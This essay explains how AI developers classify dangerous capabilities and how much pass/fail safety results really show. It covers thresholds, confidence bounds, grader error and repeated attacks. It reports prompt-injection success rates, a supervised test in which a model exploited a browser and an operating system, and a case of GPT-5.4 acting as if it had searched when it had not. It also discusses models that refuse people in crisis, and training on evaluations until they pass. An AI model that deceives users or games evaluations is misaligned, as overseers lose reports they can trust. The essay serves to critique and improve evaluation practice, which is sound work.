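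Google DeepMind states its conclusions about machine-learning research in the headings of its report on Argon. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although it acknowledged that some parts of the work are becoming automated. It based these findings on what it calls a holistic assessment of automation inside Google DeepMind.

That is more direct evidence than RE-Bench, because Google defines one of its research levels by whether AI progress has actually accelerated substantially. A company can look for signs of this in its own research, whereas a benchmark only suggests what might happen. However, outsiders have to trust Google more, because they can't inspect a company's research the way they can run a benchmark.

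### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The Critical level concerns an expert trying to create a new pathogen. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI prints an "indicative threshold" beside each score below.

| Biology test | Level | Astra's score | Indicative threshold |
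|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that 19 PhD scientists also answered | High | 41.36% (45.37%) | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | High | 63.33% (90.00%) | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | High | 48.44% (63.46%) | 36.4% |
| Packaging of a virus used in gene therapy | Critical | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Effects of mutations in a human protein | Critical | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | Critical | 0.45 | 0.75 |
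| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | Critical | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The figures in brackets count every refusal as a correct answer, so that a model can't look less able by declining to help. Where OpenAI tested several versions of Astra, the table gives the best score.

These figures are much more useful to readers than Google's. Astra exceeded the threshold on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI had set at the score of a strong human expert. On the questions about tacit knowledge, which people normally acquire only in the laboratory, Astra exceeded the threshold only if refusals count as correct answers. It stayed below the thresholds for Critical, in most cases by a wide margin. A reader who thinks 0.600 is too high a threshold for the first of the Critical tests can see that Astra would have crossed a threshold of 0.5.

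OpenAI calls the thresholds in the table indicative, so crossing one doesn't by itself make a model High or Critical. It also describes most of the thresholds for Critical as preliminary. OpenAI applies its safeguards for High to biology and has begun to prepare for models that reach Critical.

OpenAI is less open about AI self-improvement. On a test in which models look for 41 real bugs in the company's own research experiments, Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 bugs. OpenAI writes that this is below its indicative threshold for High, but it doesn't state the threshold beside the score. If the threshold is a score on this test, Astra fell between one and nine bugs short of it. Readers can't work out a similar range from Google's research score, because the tasks have no comparable maximum.

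For cyberattacks, OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that the model met the definition. A model meets it if it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Hardened systems have strong protection against attack.

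OpenAI based this conclusion on benchmarks and on tests that its own experts supervised. In one of these tests, Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. When asked to adapt its attack to the official release, Astra succeeded after another 12 hours. It also found new flaws in the core of an operating system and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours. The experts were not allowed to give it any ideas.

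Two successes of this kind are strong evidence that a model has an ability. It is harder to show that a model lacks one, since a different prompt or another week of work might have led to a success. OpenAI still had to make a judgement, because a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, including some with previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A strict reader of the definition could have argued that Astra was still High, but OpenAI chose the more demanding classification.

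### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has reached CB-1, the lower of its two levels for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. It also reports that the model hasn't led to a sustained doubling of research speed. To establish this, Anthropic has to compare its research speed with what it would have been without the model, which nobody can observe.

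Anthropic has sometimes published more about the thresholds for individual tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' tests, notes that Anthropic gave "rule-in/out thresholds" as well as results for humans and other models. A rule-in, the opposite of a rule-out, is a conclusion that the model has the ability because it scored above a chosen threshold.

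Meta couldn't rule out that Muse Spark was at the company's "high" risk level before safeguards. With safeguards in place, it judged the residual risk to be "moderate or lower". Both findings can be true, because the first is about the model's ability and the second is about what people could do with it in practice. The second depends on how well Meta's safeguards work, so better capability tests alone wouldn't confirm it.

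xAI arranges its results by domain. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, the company covers weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation under its safety framework, and describes its methods and results for each. It treats malicious use and loss of control in separate sections about the model's behaviour.

The table below compares what the developers publish to support these classifications. A dash marks a point that the statements described above leave open.

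| Developer and model | Score published | Threshold published | Rule linking them published | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | For research and manipulation, but not for cyber | Levels in words, no values for alert thresholds | No | Google, with expert review |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Yes, for many tests | Levels in words, "indicative" values for biology tests | No fixed rule for combining tests | OpenAI, whose leadership also judged the safeguards sufficient |
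| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | – | Rule-in and rule-out marks in a 2025 card | – | Anthropic |
| Meta, Muse Spark | – | – | – | Meta |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Results for each domain | – | – | xAI |

Outsiders contributed evidence to some of these decisions, but the developers made the classifications themselves. Google writes that external tests informed its verdicts on Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI used Irregular's results.

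### "Below", "cannot rule out" and "as a precaution"

Developers used to report mainly that a model was below a threshold. More recently, they have often reported that they can't rule out a dangerous ability, or that they are treating a model as dangerous as a precaution. These are claims about different things, though they sound like three degrees of danger.

Suppose a developer sets a rule-out threshold of 20% and a rule-in threshold of 60% on a test of biological knowledge. If the developer reports that a model scored 15%, below the rule-out threshold, an auditor could check the score and show if the report was false. The developer then infers that the model couldn't help an attacker much, which might be wrong even if the score is right.

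If the model scores 40%, the developer can't rule out the ability. This describes the evidence, which might be the same for a very capable model and for a harmless one that the developer has tested badly. More evidence can confirm the ability or rule it out. Google at first couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the level for weapons, but concluded after further analysis that it hadn't. OpenAI changed its finding for Astra from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in 25 days.

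The developer may also decide to treat the model as High while it looks for more evidence. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card reports that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but activated the safeguards for High anyway. A High level assigned this way describes what the company has decided to do, so whether it is true depends on whether the safeguards are in place, not on how dangerous the model is.

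Developers often combine the last two claims. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company couldn't rule out the degree of help with weapons that requires its third tier of safeguards (ASL-3), so it released the model with those safeguards. For someone worried about misuse, this is more reassuring than a bare "cannot rule out", because the company acted on its uncertainty. Similarly, OpenAI didn't wait to be sure that Astra was Critical before pausing internal work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements.

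Once a developer has applied safeguards as a precaution, though, it has less reason to spend money finding out whether the model needs them. Readers then know how the developer protects the model but not how capable it is.

### Why developers stopped ruling out abilities

A developer can rule out an ability only while models do badly on a test that any model with that ability would pass. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about virology is unlikely to be able to guide someone through a complicated laboratory procedure, but one that answers them all correctly may or may not be able to. Google writes that the knowledge covered by its multiple-choice tests is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm.

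In 2025 and 2026, models did so well on many of these tests that the results no longer distinguished one model from another. Researchers call such tests saturated. OpenAI has retired the two cyber tests it relied on to identify High models, and it is considering the same for two of the biology tests in the table above. Google foresaw that its hacking exercises would soon be too easy and had the harder set ready by the time Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12.

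New tests can let a company rule out a dangerous capability again for a while, as Google's did, but they are hard to interpret at first. OpenAI's new biology tests use unpublished experimental data, so a model can't have memorized the answers. But OpenAI says thresholds are hard to choose for most of these tests, and it expects to change both the methods and the thresholds.

The most informative experiments are also slow. Google considered early results from a randomized trial in which novices attempted biological work in a real laboratory, some with AI models and others with only the internet. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models, not Gemini 3 Pro. By the time researchers have trained the participants, run the experiment and analysed the results, developers may have released a better model. A company that must decide before then can delay the release, claim more certainty than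 it has, or apply the safeguards as a precaution. It's understandable that several companies chose to apply the safeguards, especially if they had already built them for an earlier model.

### Expert judgement and its critics

One good reason to let experts make the final decision is that tests can go wrong in ways nobody foresaw when setting a threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can attack software through known flaws. But in one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw and broke in through a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI concluded that the score might be inflated and built another test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. A company following a fixed formula would have had to accept the original score.

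Experts can also combine evidence that has no common scale. To judge a model's weapons capability, Google uses multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, attempts by specialists to extract dangerous information, and outside tests. If a model answered 90% of the questions but gave instructions that would fail in a laboratory, an average of its scores would mean very little.

Readers usually see the experts' conclusion without the reasoning that would let them check it. Samadi describes the result as institutional judgement with "only partial traceability to the decision record". Mowshowitz sees developers moving towards holistic assessment, in which they run various tests and then form an overall judgement. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe. So far, he has found the practical decisions of Google,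 OpenAI and Anthropic reasonable, but he complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

A company benefits commercially when its experts decide that a model is below a capability level, because it can release the model sooner or with fewer restrictions. The experts may be honest and still decide a close case in the company's favor. A report of "not reached" therefore needs more evidence than a classification that costs the company money, such as the one OpenAI accepted for Astra.

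Companies could reduce this problem and still let experts make the final judgment. Before testing its next model, Google could announce how many of its 13 simulated attacks the model would have to complete for Google to assume it had reached the cyber level. If the model completed at least that many and the experts still judged it to be below the level, Google would have to explain why.

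## What a pass says about the true failure rate

A developer can set a limit on the failure rate in advance, test honestly, report the result correctly and still release a model that exceeds the limit. The developer can only test the model on a sample of prompts, and the model may fail less often on that sample than it does overall.

Suppose a developer tests a model on n prompts and the model fails on x of them. The developer reports a pass when the observed failure rate, x/n, is no higher than its limit, t. Readers want to know whether the true failure rate, p, is no higher than t. The true rate is the share of prompts the model would fail on if the developer could try every prompt of the kind it sampled, and nobody can observe it.

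In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger unseen set. He recommends that developers report the number of questions and a margin of error with every score. Safety test results rarely include even the basic counts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur (2026) found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

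### Zero failures and other small counts

Suppose the model fails on none of the n prompts. If the prompts are independent, a model with true rate p gets through one of them safely with probability 1 − p, and through all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a result this good would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

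p ≈ 3/n

A developer that sees no failures in 300 prompts can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%. A model that fails on 0.5% of such prompts would still get through 300 without a failure about 22% of the time, so the developer can't claim a rate below 0.5% with the same confidence.

Detecting rarer failures takes much larger tests. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of one in a thousand has a 59% chance of showing no failures on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public test. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 2,995 prompts, or 29,956 if the true rate were one in ten thousand. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) extends the calculation to a failure rate of one in a billion, which takes about three billion runs without a failure.

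News reports can overstate what a test with no failures shows. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers who hid instructions in web pages succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%.

The same method works when there are a few failures. The upper bound is the value of p at which that many failures or fewer would happen 5% of the time. It is about 4.7/n for one failure, 6.3/n for two and 10.5/n for five. Readers who also want a lower bound can allow 2.5% of error on each side. Kaur does this for Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The observed rate is 1.2%, and the 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%.

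The formula most people learn first gives too narrow a margin of error when failures are rare. It puts the margin at 1.96 times the square root of r(1 − r)/n, where r is the observed rate. For 4 failures in 328, that gives an upper end of only 2.4%. For zero failures it gives a margin of zero, which would mean the test had proved that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on simulated tests of 100 questions and found that its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, either of which takes a few lines of code. They consider the exact method that Kaur uses slightly too cautious, but too much caution does less harm in a safety test than too little.

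### How a model over the limit can pass

Suppose the limit is 1% and the test has 500 prompts, so a model passes with 5 failures or fewer. A model with a true rate of 1.5% will fail on 7.5 prompts on average, but the number will vary from one set of prompts to another. The probability of exactly x failures is

n! / (x! (n − x)!) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Adding up the results for x = 0 to 5 gives 24%. A model that fails half again as often as the developer allows therefore has almost one chance in four of passing.

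The developer could instead require the 95% upper bound to be below the limit. With 500 prompts, a model would then pass only if it had 0 or 1 failures, since the bound for 2 failures is about 1.3%. The table shows how often models with different true rates would pass under each rule.

| True failure rate | 500 prompts, observed rate at most 1% | 500 prompts, upper bound below 1% | 5,000 prompts, upper bound below 1% |
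|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | 29% | 99% |
| 1.0% | 62% | 4% | 5% |
| 1.5% | 24% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 2.0% | 7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The stricter rule stops nearly every model that is over the limit, but with 500 prompts it also stops most models whose true rate is half the limit. To avoid both errors, a developer needs a larger test. With 5,000 prompts, a model can fail on up to 38 and still pass, and a model with a true rate of 0.5% will almost always pass.

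In the earlier invented example, the developer allowed a failure rate of 1% on 2,000 prompts. The old model passed with 18 failures and the new one with 12. Under the stricter rule, the new model would barely pass, because the upper bound for 12 failures is 0.97%, and the old model would fail, because its upper bound is 1.3%.

Engineers in neighbouring fields already use rules like this. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing software agents that learn by trial and error, requires the upper bound to be below the limit. Certifying a failure rate of 5% with 90% confidence takes about 45 trials if none fails, and the number grows rapidly as the observed rate approaches the limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) passes an AI system only if its observed rate is below the limit by a set margin. It bases the size of the test on the risks its users will accept of rejecting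 a good system and of accepting a bad one.

Comparing only the estimate with the threshold is still common, though. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists confidence bounds among the tools for arguing that a system is safe. But in its example, an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25, with no mention of how uncertain the 0.18 is.

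How much certainty to demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. This regulator should ask for at least 915 prompts without a failure before approving the release.

### Several candidates

Developers usually train several versions of a model before they release one. If three candidates each have a true rate of 1.5% and each takes an independent test of 500 prompts, each has a 76% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.76^3, or 56%. With ten candidates it is 94%, but the published sentence is the same as if the developer had tested only one.

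Real candidates are rarely independent, because they tend to be closely related and the developer probably gives them the same prompts. Miller expects even unrelated models to do poorly on the same questions, so candidates from one company will often pass or fail together. At the extreme, if all three fail on exactly the same prompts, the chance that at least one passes falls back to 24%. For real candidates, the chance is somewhere between 24% and the figure for independent candidates, and outsiders can't work out exactly what it is.

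A developer can largely remove this problem by testing the chosen candidate again on new prompts. In the independent case, a candidate that passed the first test by luck has a 24% chance of passing again, so the chance of releasing a model over the limit falls from 56% to 13%. The second test must use new prompts because the developer chose the candidate for doing well on the old ones.

### Prompts that resemble each other

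The calculations so far also assume that the prompts are independent. Test authors often write one request and reword it many times, and a model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the others.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 500 prompts consist of 20 requests with 25 wordings each, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the test gives about as much information as 147 independent prompts (500 / 3.4). With zero failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate would be about 2%, compared with 0.6% from the simple formula.

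The correlation varies widely between tests. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured it at about 0.74 for school mathematics problems generated from templates and about 0.03 for coding tasks from 12 software projects. When he drew 100 mathematics problems from 10 templates, the scores varied more than three times as much as when he drew them from 100 templates, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. These aren't safety tests, but rewordings of a harmful request are more like problems from one template than separate coding tasks. Qiu also found that a small pilot study before the main test can supply most of the correction.

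Repeated answers to one prompt cause a similar problem. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of the 328 prompts in the Claude 2 test, 1,640 in all, but counted failures by prompt. As Kaur points out, users receive individual answers, and readers can't calculate the failure rate per answer because Anthropic didn't publish the number of harmful answers. Sampling only one answer per prompt can also mislead. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, led to a different verdict from the majority of 20 answers for about 7.5% of the prompts.

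### What a pass hides even when the test is perfect

Even if a test were so large and well made that the observed failure rate equaled the true rate, reporting only a pass would leave out the margin and the trend, as it did for the two models with 18 and 12 failures.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1 reported harmless responses to 98.76% of forbidden requests, with a margin of 0.29 points, compared with 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. The failure rate fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. If Anthropic had published only that both models passed a 3% limit on failures, readers would not have seen this improvement.

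Kaur estimates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Miller shows that comparing two models question by question, rather than by their averages, reduces the uncertainty without extra testing, because it removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. Outsiders need the individual results to do this, so a pass, or even a pair of percentages, isn't enough.

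An average can also hide a dangerous weakness in one category. In an invented example, a developer tests two models on ten categories of forbidden content, with 500 prompts in each, and requires an overall failure rate of at most 1%.

| Category | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 4 failures (0.8%) | 40 failures (8%) |
| Each of the nine others | 5 failures (1%) | 1 failure (0.2%) |
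| All 5,000 prompts | 49 failures (0.98%) | 49 failures (0.98%) |

Both models pass with the same score, but Model B gives a forbidden answer to about 8% of prompts about self-harm. The problem gets worse if the categories differ in size. If only 100 of the 5,000 prompts were about self-harm, a model could fail on 40 of them and still pass, as long as it failed on no more than 10 of the rest.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend analysing each part of a test separately. A developer that sets a limit for every category would catch Model B if it used enough prompts in each. A category with no failures in 50 prompts could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%. The developer would also reject more good models by chance. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% in every category would pass each 500-prompt test 96% of the time, but would pass all ten only about 65% of the time.

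Results for Claude Opus 4.6 differ so much between two products that an average would not describe either one. According to VentureBeat, attacks with hidden instructions never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards.

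### From a rate to a number of failures

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of conversations that resemble the test prompts. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and one in 10,000 contains a request like those in the test. With a failure rate of 0.6%, the model will give about 6 forbidden answers a day in those 1,000 conversations. Applying the rate to all 10 million would give 60,000, a large overestimate, because most people aren't asking for anything forbidden. Developers rarely publish how many conversations resemble the test prompts, so readers who know the failure rate still have to guess the number of failures.

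OpenAI researchers have tried to measure directly how often a model fails in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write another. They counted the failures to forecast the rate after release, then checked the forecasts against real use. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts, which it reports in its system cards, cover only forbidden content. On those categories the new method was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%, which is close to chance. A pass on such a test may therefore be a very poor guide to whether users will see more failures or fewer.

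The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. One exception was a form of deception in which GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers expected this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product.

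### Attackers who try again

Someone who wants a forbidden answer can ask more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 63%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives the example of 392 attempts at the same rate, where the chance is 98%. It argues that developers shouldn't compare a success rate per attempt with a success rate per attacker, because the two measure different things.

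A model can pass or fail the same threshold depending on how many attempts the developer allows an attacker. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. With a limit of 1%, the model would pass on the first figure and fail on the second.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten and over 99% after a hundred.

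This is probably because some attacks have a fair chance of working and others have almost none, however often the attacker repeats them. Suppose half of all attacks never work and the other half work 2% of the time. The average is 1%, but someone who picks one attack and repeats it 100 times has only a 43% chance of succeeding, compared with 63% if every attack worked 1% of the time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by giving each query i its own probability of failure, p_i. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 minus the product of the (1 − p_i) terms.

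The formula can also underestimate the danger if the developer measured p with fixed prompts. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal and improves the next attempt, and someone who finds a prompt that works can post it online for thousands of others to use.

### Failures too rare to count

Some failures are too rare for ordinary tests to find but harmful enough that even a few matter. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs in one of every 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

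Researchers have developed ways to estimate such rates from smaller tests. Jones and colleagues sample many answers to each query and measure how likely the query is to produce a harmful one. They then use the most dangerous queries in the sample to predict how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set is. Their forecasts of misuse risk from 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand, but not to tell whether a model is just below a limit or just above it.

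*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model, which often gives harmful answers, and weight each answer by how likely the original model would have been to give it. With 500 samples per query, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains the method's weakness: the unsafe version may almost never produce some harmful answers that the original model does give. When those answers do appear, they receive enormous weights, which makes the estimate unreliable.

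In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid training another model. They have the original model begin many answers and repeatedly shift computing power to those that seem to be heading towards the harmful result. All of these methods produce a probability, so a developer that used them could report that probability as well as the absence of failures.

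### What a pass does convey

Readers learn more from a pass when the developer publishes the limit, as xAI has done. If the limit is 1% and the test had 500 prompts, a pass means the model failed on at most 5. The true failure rate is then below about 2.1% with 95% confidence, if the prompts are independent and the grading is correct. With 5,000 prompts, the bound is about 1.3%. If the developer publishes the limit but not the number of prompts, readers have an upper limit only on the observed failure rate.

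A pass also gives readers some information about the developer's procedure, provided the developer set the limit before seeing the results. In the example with 500 prompts, a model with a true rate of 3% would pass only about once in 400 tests, so even this crude rule reliably stops models that are far over the limit. If the developer chooses the limit afterwards, the rule stops no models, because the developer can always set the limit just above the score.

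*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), a study of a small model whose suggestions need outside verification before release, shows how to rule this out. The researchers fixed the sample size in advance and sealed a decision rule that compared 95% bounds, not just the observed rate, with the threshold. Kaur proposes that AI developers similarly register their harm categories, sampling plans and decision criteria before deciding on a release.

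## What the score beneath the pass measures

A larger test makes a score more precise but doesn't change what the score measures. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) states that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". It explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", the company means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built.

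Anthropic treats a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing with a given input. The developer has to define the right thing, choose the inputs, and decide who grades the answers, how hard to push the model and whether to leave the product's safeguards running. Any of these choices can turn a fail into a pass without any change to the model. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading safety evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports.

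### What counts as a failure

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes content-safety tests that check whether Claude follows the company's Usage Policy on subjects such as child exploitation and self-harm. If the policy changes, the failure rate can change too.

Suppose a developer forbids its model from looking for flaws in software and from writing code that exploits them. It sends the model 1,000 prompts about hacking, and the model gives 15 forbidden answers, 9 of which only point out flaws. The failure rate is 1.5%, above the limit of 1%. The developer then allows the model to look for flaws. Only 6 of the same answers now count as failures, so the rate falls to 0.6% and the model passes.

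Anthropic made a similar change to its rules for Claude Fable 5.1. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because people may now use the model to discover vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits. The new rule may well be sensible, since defenders need to find flaws before attackers do. But readers can't tell how much of the 60% comes from the rule and how much from more accurate safeguards.

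The developer also has to decide whether a refusal counts as a success. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic criticized refusal rates on this point in a November post. A model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm could score well without offering support or directing anyone to people who could help. Anthropic counts a bare refusal to someone in crisis as a failure.

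Suppose 200 test messages come from people in crisis. Model A refuses them all. Model B gives 3 harmful answers and 7 useless ones, and responds well to the other 190. If only harmful answers count as failures, A's failure rate is 0% and B's is 1.5%, so A passes a 1% limit and B doesn't. If useless answers count too, A fails every time and B fails 5% of the time. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently didn't refer users to help, a failure that a count of harmful answers would miss.

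*What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's guidance for grant applicants, asks for tests that measure both harmful answers and needless refusals. It also asks for cases of differing severity, so that researchers can report results for each level separately.

### Single messages and long conversations

A developer can raise or lower a score by changing the difficulty of the prompts. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic added harder tests of the model's safeguards. An unchanged model would presumably have done worse on them. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that results can also depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and on how the test arranges the possible answers.

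The length of the conversation may matter more. People often get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, and Anthropic cautions that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes one of Anthropic's examples, a user who prepares a romance scam while claiming to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they show that the user wants to target vulnerable people, which a test made of single messages can't detect.

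Anthropic therefore has one model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model answers. A single inappropriate reply from the tested model fails the whole conversation. If 100 conversations have ten replies each, and five of those conversations contain one bad reply, then 0.5% of replies are bad but 5% of conversations fail. With a limit of 1%, the developer could report a pass or a fail from the same transcripts, depending on whether it counts replies or conversations.

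Tests of long conversations have drawbacks too. Anthropic calls simulated users "useful but imperfect" and asks researchers to check them against real use where possible. These tests also tend to have fewer items. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and at least 1,000 for single messages. A model that passes all 100 conversations could still have a true failure rate of almost 3%.

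Prompts also become less informative when a developer reuses them during training. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, objects that Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of Claude 4 and used the results to guide training until the model passed most of them. This procedure guarantees that the released version passes most of those tests, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would pass tests that played no part in its training.

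### Errors by the grader

A person or a model then has to decide which answers are failures. Developers use models for most of this grading because a test can produce many thousands of answers. A grader can flag an acceptable answer (a false positive) or overlook a forbidden one (a miss), and when true failures are rare, even a low false-positive rate can distort the result.

Suppose a model gives 20,000 answers and its true failure rate is 0.5%. The grader wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable answers and misses 20% of the forbidden ones.

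| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable answers | 199 | 19,701 | 19,900 |
| All answers | 279 | 19,721 | 20,000 |

The developer would report a failure rate of 279 in 20,000, or about 1.4%, almost three times the true rate. Of the 279 flagged answers, 199 (71%) are acceptable. If the limit were 1%, the model would fail even though its true rate is 0.5%.

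In general, if p is the true failure rate, f the false-positive rate and m the miss rate, the reported rate is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

A grader can also err in the model's favour. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of acceptable answers but misses 60% of forbidden ones, a model with a true failure rate of 1.5% has a reported failure rate of 0.7% and passes.

Reviewers who check the flagged answers by hand, as Google's do for Gemini, would discard 199 of the flags in the table and keep 80. The reported rate would then fall to 0.4%, slightly below the true rate because the grader missed 20 failures.

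These error rates are realistic, at least for related systems. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess its own conversations for signs of misuse. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. This system monitors real use rather than grading evaluations, and the 78% doesn't account for harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed.

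A developer that reports only how often its grader agrees with human experts can hide the problem. The grader in the table is right about 98.9% of the answers, but a grader that never flagged anything would be right about 99.5%. Readers need both error rates to estimate the true rate from the reported one, and even small mistakes in those error rates can change the estimate substantially. If the grader's real false-positive rate were 1.2% instead of 1%, the same reported rate would imply a true rate of about 0.25%, half the original figure.

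Model graders also make systematic errors. Business Standard lists several that Anthropic describes, including a preference for longer answers and for models from the same company. A grader may also rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if harmful instructions follow. In its guidance on wellbeing, Anthropic tells researchers to compare graders with human experts and publish how closely they agree. It also says a common fault is that a model "grades itself or its relatives". Yet Anthropic uses its own models, along with human review, to grade Claude's answers in pre-release tests. The grades may still be right, but this makes the comparison with human experts more important.

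### How hard the tester tries

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the score depends heavily on elicitation, including how many attempts the model gets. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each hacking exercise and counted the exercise as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts has a 98% chance of solving an exercise at least once in 75. On 12 such exercises, it would solve between 11 and 12 on average. With a single attempt at each, it would usually solve one or none, and the developer might conclude that the model was far below the threshold.

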